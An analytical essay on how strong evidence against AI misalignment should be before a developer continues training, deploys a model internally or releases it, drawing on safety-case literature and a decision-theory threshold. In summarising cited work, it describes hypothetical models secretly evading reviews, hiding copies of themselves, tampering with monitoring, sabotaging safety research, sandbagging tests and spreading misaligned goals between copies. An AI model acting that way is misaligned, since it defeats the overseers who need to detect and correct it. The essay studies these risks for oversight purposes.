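# Standards of alignment proof for continued training, internal use and external deployment

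## Three decisions about a model and what would count as proof of alignment

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For each new model, a developer must make at least three decisions. It must decide whether to keep training the model (or start a larger run on its successor), whether to let staff and automated agents inside the company use it, and whether to release it to people outside. At each point the model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend and would not accept. The developer therefore has to decide how strong the evidence against misalignment must be before going ahead, and it is not at all obvious that the same standard should apply to all three decisions.

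### One model, from training run to release

Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what a model does. At first the model learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often by writing and running code. These attempts are automatically scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which they can test, train further or throw away.

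A model's access changes a good deal as it moves from research to deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what the model can access at each stage. During research the model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet connection. If the sandbox works as intended, the model can use only the files and tools inside it. Research can still involve a lot of activity. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks with tools) to work on one mathematical problem, and training generates so many actions that no person reviews them one by one. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job and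 alerts the security staff.

Next, employees start using the model for ordinary work, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT. This is called internal use or internal deployment. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its models. The company can still withdraw access, because it controls the machines the model runs on.

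External deployment, or release, exposes the model to more users, tasks and settings, including people who will deliberately try to make it cause harm. What the model can access then depends partly on what customers connect it to. OpenAI can block accounts or take a hosted model offline. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone can keep a copy.

An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision at each stage, and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, oversees the process. The extent of the committee's power is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has an approval right that includes the power to halt a release. Everyone in this review process works for OpenAI or sits on the Foundation's board.

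### What a case for alignment contains

The weakest evidence of alignment a developer can offer is that its tests found nothing alarming, since a developer that hardly looked could say the same. An affirmative alignment case is more demanding because it requires an argument, with evidence, that a model is not dangerously misaligned. Anthropic (2024) expected to require one under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, once a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher there or dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy called for a "strong affirmative case" about models pursuing misaligned goals but left its contents to be specified later.

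A more concrete picture comes from a group that tests models for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the matter to one kind of conduct, a model subverting the alignment and control of itself or its successors, and lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

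1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The fourth carries more weight than its place suggests. Without it, "never attempted" in the third means only that nobody noticed.

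A safety case is broader than an affirmative alignment case. It is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. An affirmative alignment case can be the core of a safety case, but the developer may instead argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried, or that containment and other safeguards would stop it. A badly misaligned model could in principle pass on either ground.

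*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and criticises AI researchers for borrowing only part of the method. Engineers start a safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is scrapped, but in AI the term has mostly meant a justification written for deployment. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, rather than because test planes don't crash. Its criticism of the emphasis on deployment is fair, although Buhl and colleagues did note that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. Nobody has yet brought AI safety cases up to the standard of aviation, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

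### Why good behaviour in tests may not be enough

A model that behaves well in ten thousand tests may still behave badly when it has an option to go rogue that could succeed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such situations "dangerous inputs" and distinguishes them from "safe inputs". A developer can observe a model on safe inputs, but it can't responsibly create dangerous ones as a test. At some point it has to infer how the model will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones. That inference is less reliable if the model can tell the two apart, since its good behaviour may be a response to being tested.

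The measurements so far are stranger than that worry suggests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use, on long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

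This is somewhat reassuring, because it counts against the simple explanation that models behave better when they think they are being tested. But it doesn't make the tests reliable. If a model's score depends on what it thinks the test is for, a model that guesses correctly can score better than it should. The study also looked at how agents handle obstacles, which is very different from testing a model that is hiding something.

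Real use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks and found new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed. It paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. But a developer can get this sort of evidence only by taking some of the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. It also describes the limits of each method.

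### Four ways to set the bar

The standard of proof, or the bar, is how strong the case must be before a decision may go ahead. A developer or regulator can adjust at least four aspects of it separately.

One is the probability of misalignment they will tolerate, which developers rarely quantify. For catastrophic harm in general, Buhl and colleagues give the example of treating a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of 10<sup>-7</sup> or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Observation alone could never show that a risk is below this threshold. Being 95 per cent confident that a yearly rate is below *p* requires roughly 3/*p* years without an event, which here is 30 million years. Anyone who sets a threshold near this level therefore needs an argument for why the system is safe.

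The kind and amount of evidence can also vary, from a clean set of test results alone to test results combined with training records, months of monitored use and an outside audit. Evidence also becomes outdated, because further training changes the model. The sketch in Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some additional training, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

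Who reviews the case also matters, because a chief executive with a launch date to meet might well accept a case that an auditor without that deadline would not. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and shared a decision to deploy with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, an independent third party typically reviews the case before it goes to the board or a regulator.

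The last element is the default, meaning what happens if nobody is convinced either way. In a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a milder version of this for capabilities. If the company could not show that a model fell short of a dangerous threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. The opposite default is to carry on until someone finds a problem, which means a model can pass when nobody knows whether it is safe. When time is short, the default probably matters more than the other three elements combined, because it applies if time runs out before anyone is convinced.

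### Reversibility and exposure

Two features of a decision affect how much proof of alignment it should require. Reversibility is how far the developer can undo the harm from a wrong decision once it notices the mistake. A mistake in a draft email takes a minute to fix, but after the email has gone to the whole company, no correction will make people unread it. Exposure is how much a model can affect, given the systems, data and people it can reach and the number of copies running. A new shop assistant with one till can lose the owner a day's takings. If the owner also gives the assistant the combination to the safe, the possible loss is much larger, even though the assistant is just as honest as before.

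Neither depends on the model alone, because the same weights may be in a sealed sandbox on Monday and have free access to the company's source code on Friday.

### Where the early frameworks put their checks

Companies began writing such rules down in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the history. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so.

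Most early checks were tied to release. The policies typically scheduled tests during training as well, but a bad result would most often have delayed the launch. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluations until recently often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Internal use seldom had a separate standard. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, applied the same deployment standards to use by employees and customers.

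OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was an early exception on the training side. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be deployed and high or below to be developed further. Both thresholds were based mainly on what a model was able to do. Only at the critical level did OpenAI want evidence about alignment, namely dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-risk tasks without explicit instruction. The framework defined deployment as release for external impact, so use by OpenAI's own staff had no separate threshold.

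In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the separate limits on deployment and further training but argued that the limit on training came too late. A rule that stops development once a model is critical lets the company build a critical model first, so thezvi argued that the company should stop when further training might plausibly produce one. The objection seems right for any danger that can arise before release. The next version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, kept the two levels, requiring safeguards before deployment for a "High" model and during development for a "Critical" one.

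Other companies' policies covered deployment and development less evenly. In METR's December 2025 count, nine of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development, but only six contained both.

### One bar or several

There is a decent argument for applying the same standard of proof to all three decisions. A misaligned model is misaligned whether it runs in a sandbox or in a customer's office, and a company with three standards may be tempted to classify an awkward decision as whichever type has the lowest standard.

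However, the same evidence is not available at each decision. Apollo Research's third claim concerns conduct during internal deployment, so nobody can demand proof of it before internal deployment starts. The stakes also differ, and may not follow the order that the early frameworks assumed. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

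Should one standard of proof govern training, internal use and release, or should the standard depend on how far the developer could undo a mistake and how much the model can reach? Even a simple rule has to address the difference between these stages. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed waiting period for tests, which could block release, internal use or the training of later checkpoints. The post chooses to block internal use and let training continue, partly because blocking training too would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. This argument for different standards is based on incentives rather than on how dangerous each stage is.

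## The argument that misalignment risk is greatest before release

Several researchers have argued that much of the danger from a misaligned model lies inside the company, where it can do damage before any customer has used it. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that AI, unlike most technologies, can pose a serious risk while its makers are still developing and testing it. METR and Apollo Research each made similar arguments at length in early 2025.

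This argument opposed the early frameworks, which tied most checks to release. *Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI* found that the safeguards in these frameworks were mainly meant to stop users from accessing dangerous capabilities. Such safeguards do little about a scheming model that staff use to work on the company's training code, with access to computing power and model weights. Anthropic had not designed even its rules for internal use with that threat in mind.

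### METR's case against relying on tests before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, begins with how ordinary products are tested. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials on medical devices before selling them. Testing before sale works because the main danger is to the customer, so a car that fails its crash test and never leaves the factory hurts nobody. Testing AI models the same way would make sense if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. METR counted its own earlier work among the efforts that had concentrated on pre-deployment tests.

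A powerful model can harm the public while it is still on its developer's computers. Someone may steal its weights and run it without the developer's safeguards. Employees may misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, at a time when few people outside know that it exists. Or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. In that case, METR warned, it might sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights to machines outside the company's control, or recruit human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen even during training. Society demands strict security for pathogens and nuclear technology before they reach the market, and METR wanted the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

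Only the last of these dangers is misalignment. A thief could use a perfectly aligned model, and so could an employee with access to a version that never refuses a request. The post is therefore partly an argument for better security, which a developer would need no matter how good its evidence of alignment was.

In a footnote, METR called training "much less reversible" than internal or public use, because the weights still exist after a training run ends and someone could still steal them. If a company takes a model off its public service, outsiders can no longer misuse it there, and if staff stop using it, the risks from their use stop too.

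For theft, this is right as long as the company keeps the weights, and few companies would want to delete a model they had just paid to train. For misalignment, the order looks wrong. Weights can't pursue any goal unless someone runs them, while the work of a model that has spent a month in the company's codebase stays there after staff switch the model off. Even the risk of theft may not differ much between the stages. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder.

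METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It said they should forecast what their next models will be able to do and avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. It also recommended that they secure the weights of existing models before developing stronger ones, and monitor both employees and AI agents. Finally, it asked them to publish how they decide to scale up, disclose dangerous capabilities, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection.

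It still treated the tests before release as probably necessary. It argued that the risk before release is real and that the usual tests come too late to address it, but it did not claim that the risk is greatest then. That stronger claim needs a further argument.

### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Apollo Research made that argument in April 2025 in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers only highly advanced general systems, more capable than any then on the market. Stix and colleagues expected developers to use these systems internally first and perhaps never release them, mostly for commercial reasons. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more used internally than sold. Selling access would also help competitors catch up.

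In the first scenario, the company loses control of a model that it uses for research. Staff give the model the broad task of improving AI research and development. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so they give it bigger projects, more computing power and less supervision. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective slow it down. Each time it secretly gets round one of these obstacles, it gets more done, which reinforces the habit. Eventually it hides copies of itself, tampers with the monitoring and sabotages safety research that might expose it. By the time anybody notices, the model may be running in too many parts of the company to remove easily.

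Even an aligned model could cause trouble in this scenario by speeding up research. Stix and colleagues assume that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, so algorithms are 3<sup>*t*</sup> times as efficient after *t* years. If a model triples the yearly factor, efficiency grows as 9<sup>*t*</sup>. Since 9<sup>½</sup> = 3, the company then makes what was a year's progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would require a yearly factor of 27 and cut that time to four months.

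Either way, the numbers illustrate an assumption and are not evidence that a model can do this. But they show why speed matters to a standard of proof. If each model is replaced twice as fast, staff have half as long to find out what is wrong with it.

In the second scenario, a company, or a few executives within it, could use advanced internal systems to gain economic and political power without anyone outside noticing. The extreme case is a coup, which would need far fewer human conspirators than past coups did. No model has to be misaligned for this to happen, so proof of alignment would not prevent it.

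Stix and colleagues admitted that their account of how companies use models internally was speculative, because companies had published so little about it. They recommended that developers test for scheming before internal use, restrict who can use which model and for what, and set up two internal bodies to oversee these decisions. They also wanted developers to share safety documents with selected staff and government agencies before internal use, and to plan with governments for emergencies.

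### The argument in outline

METR and Apollo Research make much the same argument about misalignment, and it has four premises:

1. To do serious damage, a misaligned model needs access to important systems more than it needs users.
2. The models in internal use are the developer's most capable, and often its least restricted.
3. A misaligned model in internal use can affect the models that come after it.
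4. People outside the company can't see any of this, so they can't correct it.

If all four are true, deciding to use a model internally may carry more misalignment risk than deciding to release it. Some are better supported than others.

### Access to the company's own systems

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal and released systems on how companies configure them, what access they involve, what work they do and what outsiders can observe.

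| | Released system | System in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, limits on use | Fewer safeguards; sometimes a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request |
| Access | Customers use a metered and logged interface with limited permissions | Staff can change its instructions and tools; it may run code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems |
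| Tasks | Services for customers, with little access to the company's data or infrastructure | AI research, analysis of detailed user data, business strategy |
| Visibility | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all notice problems | Outsiders learn what the company chooses to disclose |

The access row is the most important for misalignment. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, model weights and security controls. This access would be especially useful to a model acting to avoid correction.

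Still, released models are less confined than the table suggests. Customers can connect a released agent to their own source code and servers, and a misaligned agent at a bank or hospital could do a great deal of harm. The developer's systems differ in that they also produce and supervise AI models, so a model with access to them could weaken the checks that are supposed to catch it.

For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) defines internal models by how developers use them. It counts any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the model is also available to the public.

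On this definition, the danger comes from the task and doesn't end at release. A model that writes training code before release will probably still be writing it afterward.

The premise also applies much less to training than to internal use, because a model in a working sandbox has little access to anything. Training does shape the goals a model will carry into internal use, and METR thought a model might misbehave during training itself. But "before release" covers both continued training and internal use, which involve very different levels of access, and the argument mainly concerns internal use.

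### The most capable models and the fewest restrictions

Developers use their best models internally before anyone else gets them, for varying lengths of time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, reported that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal use. Delaney and colleagues think this period has since shortened. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April and released it, at first, only to selected cybersecurity partners.

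Some researchers expect the gap to widen again once models can do AI research themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected companies to release them. One participant predicted that companies would keep the full model and sell cheaper models trained on its output. The sample is small, and some participants pointed to pressures to release, including the need for revenue and the industry's habit of boasting.

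The claim about restrictions is weaker than it looks, because the safeguards that developers remove for internal use, such as refusal training and content filters, mostly protect against people who make harmful requests. Removing them makes it easier for an employee to misuse the model but doesn't give the model goals of its own. Misalignment risk depends more on whether the developer also relaxes its monitoring and permissions. Stix and colleagues give a reason to expect that it will, namely that a company has a strong commercial incentive to make a product reliable for customers and a weaker one to make it reliable for staff.

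Delaney and colleagues ask a developer to argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. This standard doesn't require the developer to show that internal use is free of risk, but the wider the capability gap between the internal model and public ones, the more the developer has to prove.

### Damage that passes to later models

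A bad change to a training pipeline can do more harm than a bad answer to a customer, because it can affect every model that comes out of the pipeline. According to Delaney and colleagues, a misaligned model might poison the artificial text on which developers train new models, or the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. It might also corrupt the training code, or the AI graders that score a new model's behaviour. The effects could compound over several generations of models and be hard to detect.

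Kwon and Casper make a related point by describing internal use as "upstream" of release. The models that companies use for research today help determine which models the public gets later, and how soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude plays a very active role in designing the next Claude.

If this premise is true, it is the strongest reason for a strict standard for internal use, because withdrawing the first model would not repair its successors. It is also the hardest premise to test, and Delaney and colleagues describe what a model with this kind of access could do, not a case in which one did it. Influence over a successor also does not guarantee control of its goals, since a model might easily damage the next training run without managing to pass on its own goals.

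Misalignment might also spread between copies of the same model. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes a model that passes its tests honestly because its motives are largely benign at that point. Later, one copy receives an unusually ambitious task and adopts a dangerous goal. It leaves traces of the goal in shared code or memory files, where other copies pick it up, or it tampers with the servers they run on.

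A version of this much milder than a covert plot has already occurred in public. xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler on the social network X for a period, and Redwood Research treats this as a case of a character trait spreading during use. If misalignment can arise after internal use begins, even a perfect check beforehand would miss it, and the evidence of alignment could go out of date without any further training.

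### What outsiders can't see

When a released model misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and competitors point it out. Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces no such signals. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans before testing begins. In AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), companies decide when to report worrying behaviour, under very light federal regulation. The America First Policy Institute describes a voluntary testing arrangement, but its timing still depends on release, since the US government gets access for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to other trusted partners.

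When a model is secret, fewer people can notice a mistake, and those who can may have reasons to keep quiet, so the mistake lasts longer. Secrecy also makes the argument's other premises harder to check, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to be misaligned.

Unlike the other premises, this one describes something that companies can change whenever they like. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. Such access still depends on the companies' consent. Outsiders who have only a developer's written account may be unable to tell whether it understates the risk.

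### Release adds copies, users and settings

The obvious objection is that release makes almost every kind of failure more likely. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every ten million tasks. Staff who give it a million tasks have roughly a one in ten chance of seeing the failure, but if the public gives it a hundred million tasks a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

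*Beware delaying public deployment*, a prominent mid-2026 post on an AI Futures blog, supports the argument but accepts that a model would need greater capabilities to take over the world from inside a company than it would after release. It argues that release would still be too late to intervene, because a model used internally for research would by then have shaped the goals of the model up for release. If the new model were misaligned and far more capable than people, it might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre anyone who wanted to delay its release, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it.

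This is a good reply if AI systems do nearly all the research on their successors and can pass on their goals. It is much less convincing while people still choose the training methods and examine the results, because they have another chance to catch the problem before release. It also doesn't address failures that happen once in ten million tasks, which can occur without any plot or inherited goals if a system has enough users. Release may well be the riskier decision for ordinary unreliability, while internal use is riskier for deliberate sabotage of AI development.

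### The developer can watch the model and stop it

A company also has more control over a model that only its own staff use. It knows who is using the model, can record what the model does and can withdraw access within minutes. Once the model is released, the company may learn of a problem only after it has harmed a customer.

How much this helps depends on how good the monitoring is. In 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. The findings exposed weaknesses in the monitoring, but they also support testing it this way, because Anthropic could learn of the weaknesses from someone it had invited. Delaney and colleagues consider arguments based on controls strongest when someone regularly tries to defeat those controls.

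Speed is harder to deal with. A person can review a change to the training code, but perhaps not ten thousand changes a day. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, and how. This would help outsiders judge whether to take "we can stop it" seriously, because a developer can only stop what it notices, and by then it may already have used some of the code to train the next model.

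### Present models may be too weak

The remaining objection is that a model may be misaligned and still lack the skill to do lasting harm. Delaney and colleagues divide the question into means, motive and opportunity. A lack of means can support a safety case regardless of the model's motives. Anthropic relied partly on this argument in its risk report on Mythos Preview, arguing that the model was not careful or strategic enough to spread misalignment without people noticing fairly quickly. Redwood Research largely agreed.

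It agreed but warned that this would probably stop being true soon. The argument from weakness becomes less convincing as models get better at planning, hacking and stealth, and a developer might not notice when it fails, because a model could deliberately do badly in the tests. Even if earlier models never tried to spread misalignment, this may only mean that they weren't capable of it.

So the objection succeeds for some models, but we can infer little from that about the next one. Delaney and colleagues would have developers treat it that way. They would give a developer 14 days to submit a comprehensive new safety case if a model's means, motive or opportunity increased enough to invalidate most of the existing one.

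## How reversibility and exposure would set the bar for each decision

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to go ahead with a model that may be misaligned. Let *p* be the probability that the model is misaligned, *B* the benefit of going ahead if it isn't, and *L* the loss if it is. Holding the model back gains nothing and loses nothing. On average, going ahead pays only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss:

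(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*

Solving for *p* gives the limit below which the probability of misalignment has to fall:

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the developer should go ahead only if *p* is below 1 per cent. If the two are equal, *p* only has to be below 50 per cent. The formula has no term for the stage a model has reached, so training, internal use and release need different standards of proof only if they differ in *B* or *L*.

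### Belt buckles, drugs and juries

The reasoning is much older than frontier AI. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb test wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

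Some philosophers replied that scientists should report only the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, which takes the same kind of judgment. A safety team that reports a 1 per cent chance of misalignment has also had to decide when it had checked enough to stand behind the number.

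In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed a formula for how sure a jury should be before it convicts. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + *D*<sub>g</sub>/*D*<sub>i</sub>), where *D*<sub>g</sub> is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *D*<sub>i</sub> is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury needs to be about 91 per cent sure.

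This is the same rule. Acquitting a guilty person corresponds to going ahead with a misaligned model, which causes a loss of *L*. Convicting an innocent person corresponds to holding back a good model, which gives up *B*. Kaplan's threshold then becomes 1/(1 + *L*/*B*), or *B*/(*B* + *L*). Unlike a criminal court, which has to be very sure of guilt before it punishes anyone, a developer facing a large loss has to be very sure the model is aligned before it goes ahead.

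Legal scholars still disagree about using such formulas in court. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* argued that mathematical methods conflict with other important values in a trial, while Günther's *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026) defends a threshold based on expected loss. Tribe's objection is weaker here because a company deciding whether to use a model has no defendant whose rights it must respect.

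### Splitting the loss

A single figure for *L* doesn't distinguish mistakes a developer can fix from those it can't. If a misaligned model damages some code and staff notice within a day, they can restore the old version. But if the model has already corrupted the training of its successor, or copied itself to computers outside the company, they may never fully repair the harm.

Let *R* be the recoverable loss, *I* the irreversible loss, and *q* the probability that a misaligned model does irreversible harm before anyone catches it. Then

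*L* = *qI* + (1 − *q*)*R*

Exposure mainly affects *q*. A model with access to more systems has more ways to do lasting harm, and more copies give it more chances. If each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm before staff catch it, and the copies act independently, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies does such harm is about 9.5 per cent. Good monitoring lowers *q*, because staff catch the model sooner.

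Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the risk of using a model, which builds up month by month, from the risk of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the advance and not on its speed. A risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 3 per cent over three months and 11 per cent over a year. The benefits of using a model also build up, so longer use doesn't necessarily call for a stricter bar. But a developer that weighed a year's benefits against a month's risk would set its bar far too low.

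### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. Let the irreversible loss be 10,000 and the recoverable loss 100.

| Decision | *q* | *B* | *L* | *p* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in an isolated sandbox | 0.01 | 10 | 199 | 4.8% |
| Training in a sandbox that leaks | 0.10 | 10 | 1,090 | 0.9% |
| Internal use with wide access | 0.10 | 10 | 1,090 | 0.9% |
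| Release through a monitored service | 0.03 | 20 | 397 | 4.8% |
| Release of open weights | 0.30 | 20 | 3,070 | 0.65% |

For internal use, the loss is 0.10 × 10,000 + 0.90 × 100 = 1,090, and the limit on *p* is 10/1,100, or about 0.9 per cent.

A model with a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned could therefore stay in training, and the company could sell access to it, but staff should not give it wide access to the company's own systems. Companies normally use a model internally before they sell it, and they could still do so by starting with a version that can't change training code. This restriction would lower *q* and so reduce the proof required.

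The result for monitored release depends on the assumption that a misaligned model has fewer routes to irreversible harm through customers' systems than through the developer's own. Anyone who expects mass use to create more routes would choose a higher *q*. If *q* is 0.10, the limit for monitored release falls to 1.8 per cent, still twice the limit for internal use because the assumed benefit is twice as large.

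The leaking sandbox is the most important row in the table. When containment fails, *q* rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and the limit drops from 4.8 to 0.9 per cent, exactly as for internal use with wide access. The company may still call the activity training, but the model can now reach as much as one in internal use. The bar should therefore depend on access and not on the name of the stage. Charnock and colleagues took a similar approach when they defined internal models by the tasks they perform. It also follows that a developer relying on the looser limit has to prove that its sandbox works. (Stolen weights, METR's reason for calling training hard to reverse, would be a loss even if the model were aligned, so they need a separate calculation.)

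The percentages depend heavily on the guess for *I*, the irreversible loss. If *I* were 1,000,000, the limit would be about 0.1 per cent for isolated training and 0.01 per cent for internal use. The ratio between the limits depends much less on *I*. When irreversible loss dominates, each limit is roughly *B*/(*qI*), so *I* cancels out when we compare two decisions that could end in the same catastrophe. People who disagree about how bad that catastrophe would be can still agree that wide internal use needs a bar about ten times as strict as isolated training.

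### How much evidence that takes

A limit on *p* doesn't tell a developer how much testing to do. That also depends on how likely misalignment seemed before the tests.

Suppose the developer starts with a 20 per cent probability that the model is misaligned. To bring that probability below the limit for isolated training, it needs evidence about five times as likely to come from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. The ratio rises to about 27 for internal use with wide access and about 38 for releasing the weights.

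Behavioural tests may never provide that much evidence. Suppose one misaligned model in ten can behave well in any test the developer sets. An aligned model is then at most ten times as likely as a misaligned one to produce a clean record, however many tests the developer runs. That would be enough for isolated training but far too little for wide internal use. The developer would need either to find other evidence, such as monitoring that reliably detects subversive reasoning, or to reduce the model's access.

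The starting estimate can also outweigh the test evidence. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, found this problem in a proposal to lower the standard of proof for serial felons to roughly 70 per cent. A jury that was already more than 70 per cent sure of guilt because of the defendant's record could convict even if the evidence in court pointed towards innocence. An AI developer could make the same mistake in the model's favour. If its earlier models had behaved well, it might start with a 0.5 per cent estimate that the new model is misaligned. The new model could then stay under the 0.9 per cent limit even if its test results were almost twice as likely to come from a misaligned model as from an aligned one. A developer should have to defend its starting estimate as well as its tests.

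### When waiting is worth it

A model that meets the standard may still be worth holding back for a while. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the simple version from Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), a landowner must decide whether to develop land now or leave it alone until the next period. Development is permanent, but by the next period the owner will know whether the land is worth more developed or preserved.

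An owner who waits can choose whichever turns out better. An owner who develops now can't, and neither can one who commits now to whichever looks better on average. The advantage of choosing later is

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where *D* and *P* are the future values of the developed and the preserved land, and E means the average over what the owner might learn. It is never negative, because picking the better option in each case does at least as well on average as picking one option for every case. It can still be smaller than what the owner loses by waiting.

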